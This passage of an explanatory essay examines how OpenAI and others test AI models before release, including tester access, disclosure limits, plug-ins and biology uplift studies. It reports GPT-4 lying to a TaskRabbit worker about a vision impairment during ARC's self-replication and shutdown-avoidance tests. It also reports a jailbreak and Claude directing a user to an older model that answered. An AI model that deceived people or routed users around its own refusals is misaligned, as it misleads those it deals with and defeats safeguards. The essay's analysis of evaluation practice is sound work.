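The Red Teaming Network partly corrected the geographic gap. Anyone could apply, and OpenAI said it wanted members from different parts of the world. It did not require experience with AI systems, so the gap in experience remained unless OpenAI trained the people it picked. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), Lama Ahmad and colleagues at the company treated the choice of testers, the model version they receive and their instructions as decisions to make deliberately for each campaign. Better instructions would have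 helped the testers Labenz described.

### Which model they were given

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could act on its own to gain resources, copy itself and avoid being shut down. Its researchers put the model in a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand work to copies of itself. They then gave it separate tasks, such as installing a language model on a new server, hiding its traces on the server it was using and running a phishing attack on a particular person.

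In the best-known example, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The deception worked, but based on these preliminary experiments, ARC judged the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves.

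ARC could not fine-tune the model by training it further on the tasks being tested. It also lacked the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that both improvements were relevant to the limits ARC had found, and wrote that a reliable judgement would require ARC to fine-tune the final model itself.

These limits mattered so much because ARC's result was reassuring. The full version of a model can probably do any dangerous thing a restricted version can, but it may also succeed where the restricted version fails, as White found in chemistry once he added tools.

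Both limits came up again in Criddle's report. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models to see how far someone could push them towards misuse, such as making a virus more transmissible. According to Criddle, it had done so only in a limited way, with an older, less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o, an earlier model, but none for newer ones. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Criddle that skipping such tests could lead companies to underestimate the worst risks. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for this kind of fine-tuning and that it was confident in its own methods.

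The company was also still testing "checkpoints", versions of a model from shortly before training ended. A former member of its technical staff called it "bad practice" to release a model other than the one evaluated. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. That may have been true in 2025, but OpenAI had reported relevant differences for GPT-4.

ARC's evaluation team later became a separate nonprofit, METR, which has since gained much better access, especially at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes its pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

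METR's next important finding came from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, for which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

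Anthropic has since gone further. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), it announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Syzov (2026) reports in a Ukrainian article that six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Labenz had asked OpenAI for far less. But the arrangement covers only one company and a handful of specialists, and doesn't extend to experts hired for a short time, such as a chemist or lawyer working 20 hours.

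### Who decided, and who could speak

OpenAI decided what to do with the testers' advice. It wrote in the GPT-4 system card that taking part was not an endorsement of its release plans or its policies. This disclaimer protected the testers' reputations and let OpenAI publish their names even if some of them thought the model wasn't ready.

A tester could not make OpenAI fix anything either. Paul Röttger saw the model refuse a prompt after he had reported it, but one that Labenz reported during the project still worked on later versions. It asked the model to trick someone into revealing personal information and made the criminal purpose plain. Labenz tried it on each new version of GPT-4 through 2023 and wrote to OpenAI each time it worked. The company thanked him for the feedback. GPT-4 Turbo, released that November, finally refused the original wording, though not a subtler one.

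He could have gone public sooner but held back partly because he feared damaging the relationship between his company, Waymark, and OpenAI, which featured Waymark on its website. Others had less to lose, but OpenAI warned applicants to its later network that projects would often involve confidentiality agreements.

METR's recent work shows how the terms can differ. For the October review, Anthropic could still veto publication or remove any part of the text. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. Syzov reports that under the terms announced that month, Anthropic has no veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. The terms also let METR say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

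Redactions can still remove a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to tell readers what kind of evidence was missing. Its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Readers therefore know that METR disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, though they can't check all of its reasoning.

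What testers can see and whom they can tell depends on the company's consent. When Criddle wrote in 2025, companies had promised the American and British governments that official safety institutes could test their models, but those promises were voluntary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told her that no regulation required companies to tell the public about "all the scary capabilities".

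Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models itself and restrict their sale. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials can therefore overrule a developer, which no member of the GPT-4 red team could do. In the United States, Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large developers of frontier models to have annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law of its kind. An annual audit may still come too late for a particular release, because companies now release several models a year.

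## What testing before release can miss

On 23 March 2023, nine days after launching GPT-4, OpenAI began connecting ChatGPT to plug-ins. OpenAI's announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), described them as "eyes and ears" for language models. A language model on its own can only produce text, so someone or something else has to act on what it writes. Some plug-ins could do this, for example by ordering groceries or booking a table. Twelve outside companies supplied the first plug-ins, and OpenAI added a web browser and a program for running code.

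OpenAI could add a new service without retraining the model, because ChatGPT gave the model a description of the plug-in and instructions for using it. But the red team had mostly tested a model that wrote text for a person to read, and the new system could also fetch current information and act on it. A fraudulent email does harm only once it is sent. Testers who judged GPT-4's emails in the autumn of 2022 could assume that a person would have to send them, but a plug-in can let the model send them itself.

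No one could test every combination of plug-ins in advance, either. Users chose which ones to switch on, and even 12 plug-ins make 66 possible pairs. One of the 12, Zapier, connects to more than 5,000 other apps, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1*. OpenAI was also inviting developers from a waiting list to build more plug-ins.

José Hernández-Orallo, a tester and professor in Valencia who studies how to evaluate AI, told Murgia that "the system is frozen", meaning it no longer learned and had no memory. "But what if we give it access to the internet?" he asked. Dan Hendrycks, another tester and the director of the Center for AI Safety, feared a world in which humans were "out of the loop". He imagined a chatbot that could post someone's private information, get into a bank account or send the police to a house, and he wanted "much more robust safety evaluations"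 before chatbots were given such powers.

OpenAI replied that it had tested plug-ins before launching them and would update GPT-4 regularly. Its announcement supports the first claim. It reports that internal and outside testers found that plug-ins released without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions. Months earlier, White had likewise found that the safeguards he encountered did not hold once he connected the model to tools. OpenAI limited its browser to retrieving pages, ran code without internet access and gave plug-ins to a small group of users first.

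So OpenAI did treat the connected system as something new that needed its own tests. Hendrycks's center was more worried about the pace. It noted in its newsletter that Anthropic gave its own model access to Zapier about a week later, and thought OpenAI had probably put pressure on its competitor. That is plausible, though Anthropic may already have been planning to do this.

### Three assumptions behind the reassurance

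Anyone who takes a red team's work as sufficient proof that a model is safe to release has to assume the following:

1. Experts find the serious dangers before release.
2. Further training removes the dangers they find.
3. The released system stays like the one they tested.

OpenAI never made this argument in full, and its system card contradicts parts of it. But readers could easily have inferred it from the newspaper's account of alarming discoveries followed by retraining.

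Paul Röttger, the tester who worked on hate speech, doubted that experts could find every risk. He told Smith a week after the launch that developers were getting better at handling known risks, but that "unknown risks will emerge" as more people used the models. People can ask a language model to do almost anything, and it will usually try. OpenAI had guessed which areas were most dangerous, tested those and adjusted as it went. In the card, it described the exercise as "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks".

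A failure too rare for testers to find could still happen many times a day after release. Suppose the testers worked 2,000 hours in total, the top of the range implied by Murgia's figures, and tried one prompt a minute, for a total of 120,000 prompts. If these prompts were random and a certain kind of failure never appeared, the testers could be 95% confident only that it happens less than about once in 40,000 prompts. A service handling a million prompts a day could still produce it about 25 times a day.

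Expert red-teamers choose their prompts deliberately, so they are most likely to find dangers that someone has already imagined. A skilled tester finds the failures an attacker would look for much faster than random prompting would, but may never find the ones that ordinary users run into by accident.

The assumption that training removes the problems testers find is weaker. Murgia wrote that OpenAI could "ensure" such results would not appear, but OpenAI wrote only that it had reduced the risk in many of the areas the testers identified, and that "many risks still remain". Refusal training makes a model less likely to give a harmful answer, but it may not delete what the model learned about the subject. Röttger described the difficulty as a conflict between being helpful and being harmless: "if you follow every instruction, you're going to follow harmful instructions."

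Three years later this was still a problem in much stronger models. In April 2026, Gabriel J.X. Dance reported in The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* that the newspaper had tried a standard jailbreak on ChatGPT, which then discussed a lethal virus in detail. Anthropic had adjusted its chatbot Claude to refuse questions about a particular threat to agriculture, but the change did not cover an earlier version that people could still use. When the newspaper asked, Claude refused and suggested continuing with the earlier version, which answered. Anthropic said that it offered older models on purpose, because they were less likely to provide harmful information.

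Plug-ins are the clearest reason to doubt that the released system will stay the same as the tested one. The regular updates OpenAI promised for GPT-4 are another, since an update can fix one fault and introduce a different one. A system can also change during a test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a later product that browses the web, runs code and connects to a user's files. While the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing it, the agent apparently stopped running long chains of searches and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It then scored lower than an older model on some of the tests.

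Testing before release can also miss changes in people's behaviour. Heather Frase, another of the testers, had experience with operational tests of major defence systems, which put equipment into realistic conditions instead of a developer's laboratory. "Things behave differently once they're actually in use in the real environment," she told Murgia. She expected the risks to grow as more people used the technology, so she wanted testing to continue after the launch.

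### What the testers proposed instead

Frase's public ledger would record incidents involving language models, as existing systems do for cybersecurity and consumer fraud. It would help most with dangers that experts miss, because users in many places could report the same fault before anyone at the company thought to look for it.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, now runs a public monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), covers the New York Times report and includes an AI-written summary of the news coverage. The monitor is useful for tracking what journalists discover, but it differs considerably from Frase's idea, because a fraud register collects reports from victims who may never have spoken to a journalist.

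Sara Kingsley suggested a warning label so that people who knew the frequent problems could prepare a "safety valve". For instance, a label could have warned Farsi speakers that the model invented facts more often in Farsi than in English. But a model's risks depend on its version and on the tools connected to it, so the label would need constant revision. Kingsley seems to have accepted this, since she also said that "the work is never done". A label also wouldn't stop malicious users, and might even help them.

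Aviv Ovadya's proposal went furthest beyond the model itself. He proposed "violet teaming", in which people use a new model to protect the institutions that the same model might damage. The name combines red and blue, after the teams that attack and defend a system in computer security. He suggested to Marketplace that developers give early access to people building tools to detect fraud or manipulation, and do as much of this as possible before release.

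This has an advantage over fixing the model, because a bank with better fraud detection is also safer from other companies' models. But it takes time, and Ovadya said the economic incentives to slow down weren't there. OpenAI had seven months between the end of GPT-4's main training and its launch, so some early work of this kind would have been possible.

Ovadya also questioned whether companies should decide alone what to release. He wanted randomly chosen groups of people, representative of those affected, to help set the limits. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had tried this on his advice in small pilots on climate misinformation in five countries. A similar plan at Twitter had stalled after the company laid off nearly everyone he was working with.

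### Testing as one layer among several

OpenAI's best defence is that it never intended the red team to guarantee safety. Ahmad and colleagues describe red teaming as a way to discover new risks, stress-test existing safeguards and help build better measurements. OpenAI has also said that "no single process" can capture everything that matters. In 2023 it combined the testers' work with usage rules, automatic classifiers and monitoring after launch.

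Monitoring a model after release can catch what testers could not have seen, because it shows how people use the model over time. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company blocked them although no law required it to. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI suspended offending accounts but did not notify the authorities.

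Several safeguards protect better than one if they fail for different reasons. If refusals stop nine dangerous requests in ten and monitoring catches nine in ten of the rest, only one in a hundred gets through. But both can fail for the same reason. Susan Monarez, a former director of the American public health agency CDC, warned in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that bad actors could "hide in plain sight" behind research that looks legitimate. That appearance might lead the model to answer and the monitor to let the conversation pass. A developer also can't monitor a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers.

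### From a frightening answer to measured uplift

All of this matters less if the model's answers don't help anyone do harm. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the resources they already had. A frightening answer may provide no uplift because it is wrong, as White's first syntheses were, or because it repeats what a search engine would have found. Even a correct answer may be useless to someone without the skill or materials to follow it. To measure uplift, researchers have to give similar people the same task, some with the model and some without.

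For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

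GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and a study of this size could detect only very large effects. OpenAI also found no sign that GPT-4 saved time, although its red team had reported saving several hours in some cases. The two results may not conflict, since most participants needed only 20 to 30 minutes for each task and so had little time to save. For security reasons, the participants used GPT-4 without tools, so the study did not test the combination of GPT-4 and tools that had worried White.

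Written answers also can't show whether someone would succeed in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used harmless materials to work through tasks that together model the production of a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

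Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, though chance could explain either gap. They also tended to get further through each procedure before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

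The headline result is less reassuring than it sounds, because so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, and companies have released much stronger models since. Neither this trial nor OpenAI's study tested chemistry, the subject that opens Murgia's article.

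In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon had 527 people with limited training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a model that Amazon had not yet released, and others used only the internet. In chemistry, experts rated 69% of the model's instruction as at least equal to an expert's. Yet the plans written with the model's help did not meet the team's test for material uplift.

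To pass that test, the model had to clearly improve plans both when people used it to write them from scratch and when they used it to revise them. The team saw some improvement in the non-scientific parts of revised chemistry plans, but only the radiological plans passed. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters before a wider release. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are predictions. Still, the chemistry result shows that a model can sound like an expert without giving people a measurable advantage over a search engine.

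### Acting before the evidence is in

OpenAI no longer waits for proof that a model makes it easier to cause harm before tightening safeguards. In July 2025 it rated ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical capability, which triggered stricter safeguards. The threshold for that rating was that a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" of this but was taking a precautionary approach, because a series of small improvements could together push a model past the threshold.

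The expert tests behind the rating had mixed results. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, especially for people with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced user back by months. OpenAI prioritized biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and used the results as indicators for chemistry too.

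Fortune (2025) noted that this was the first OpenAI product to receive the rating, and wrote that the rating meant the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. This presented a precaution as a finding, much as Murgia had presented a reduction in risk as a guarantee by writing "ensure". In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, praised the decision as an example for other developers. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

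That same summer, an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before its release. Relman told The New York Times that it gave him a plan for a biological attack and answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. He was so shaken that he went for a walk. The company added some safeguards, but he considered them insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the company.

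Other scientists gave the newspaper more than a dozen conversations, many from models that were already public. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT who has advised Anthropic and OpenAI, supplied several of them. The companies said the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act. The companies have an interest in saying so, but the newspaper reported no comparison with people using only the internet, so the conversations can't show how much the models added.

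The newspaper quoted two experts on users more skilled than the novices in Hong's trial. Jens Kuhn, a specialist in biological weapons, thought some of the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist, doubted that an amateur could make a virus, comparing it to taking apart a Swiss watch and putting it back together, but he was concerned about experienced people using AI. Testing novices can't resolve that concern. OpenAI's 2024 study did include experts, who gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, but the experts had also used a special version that never refused.
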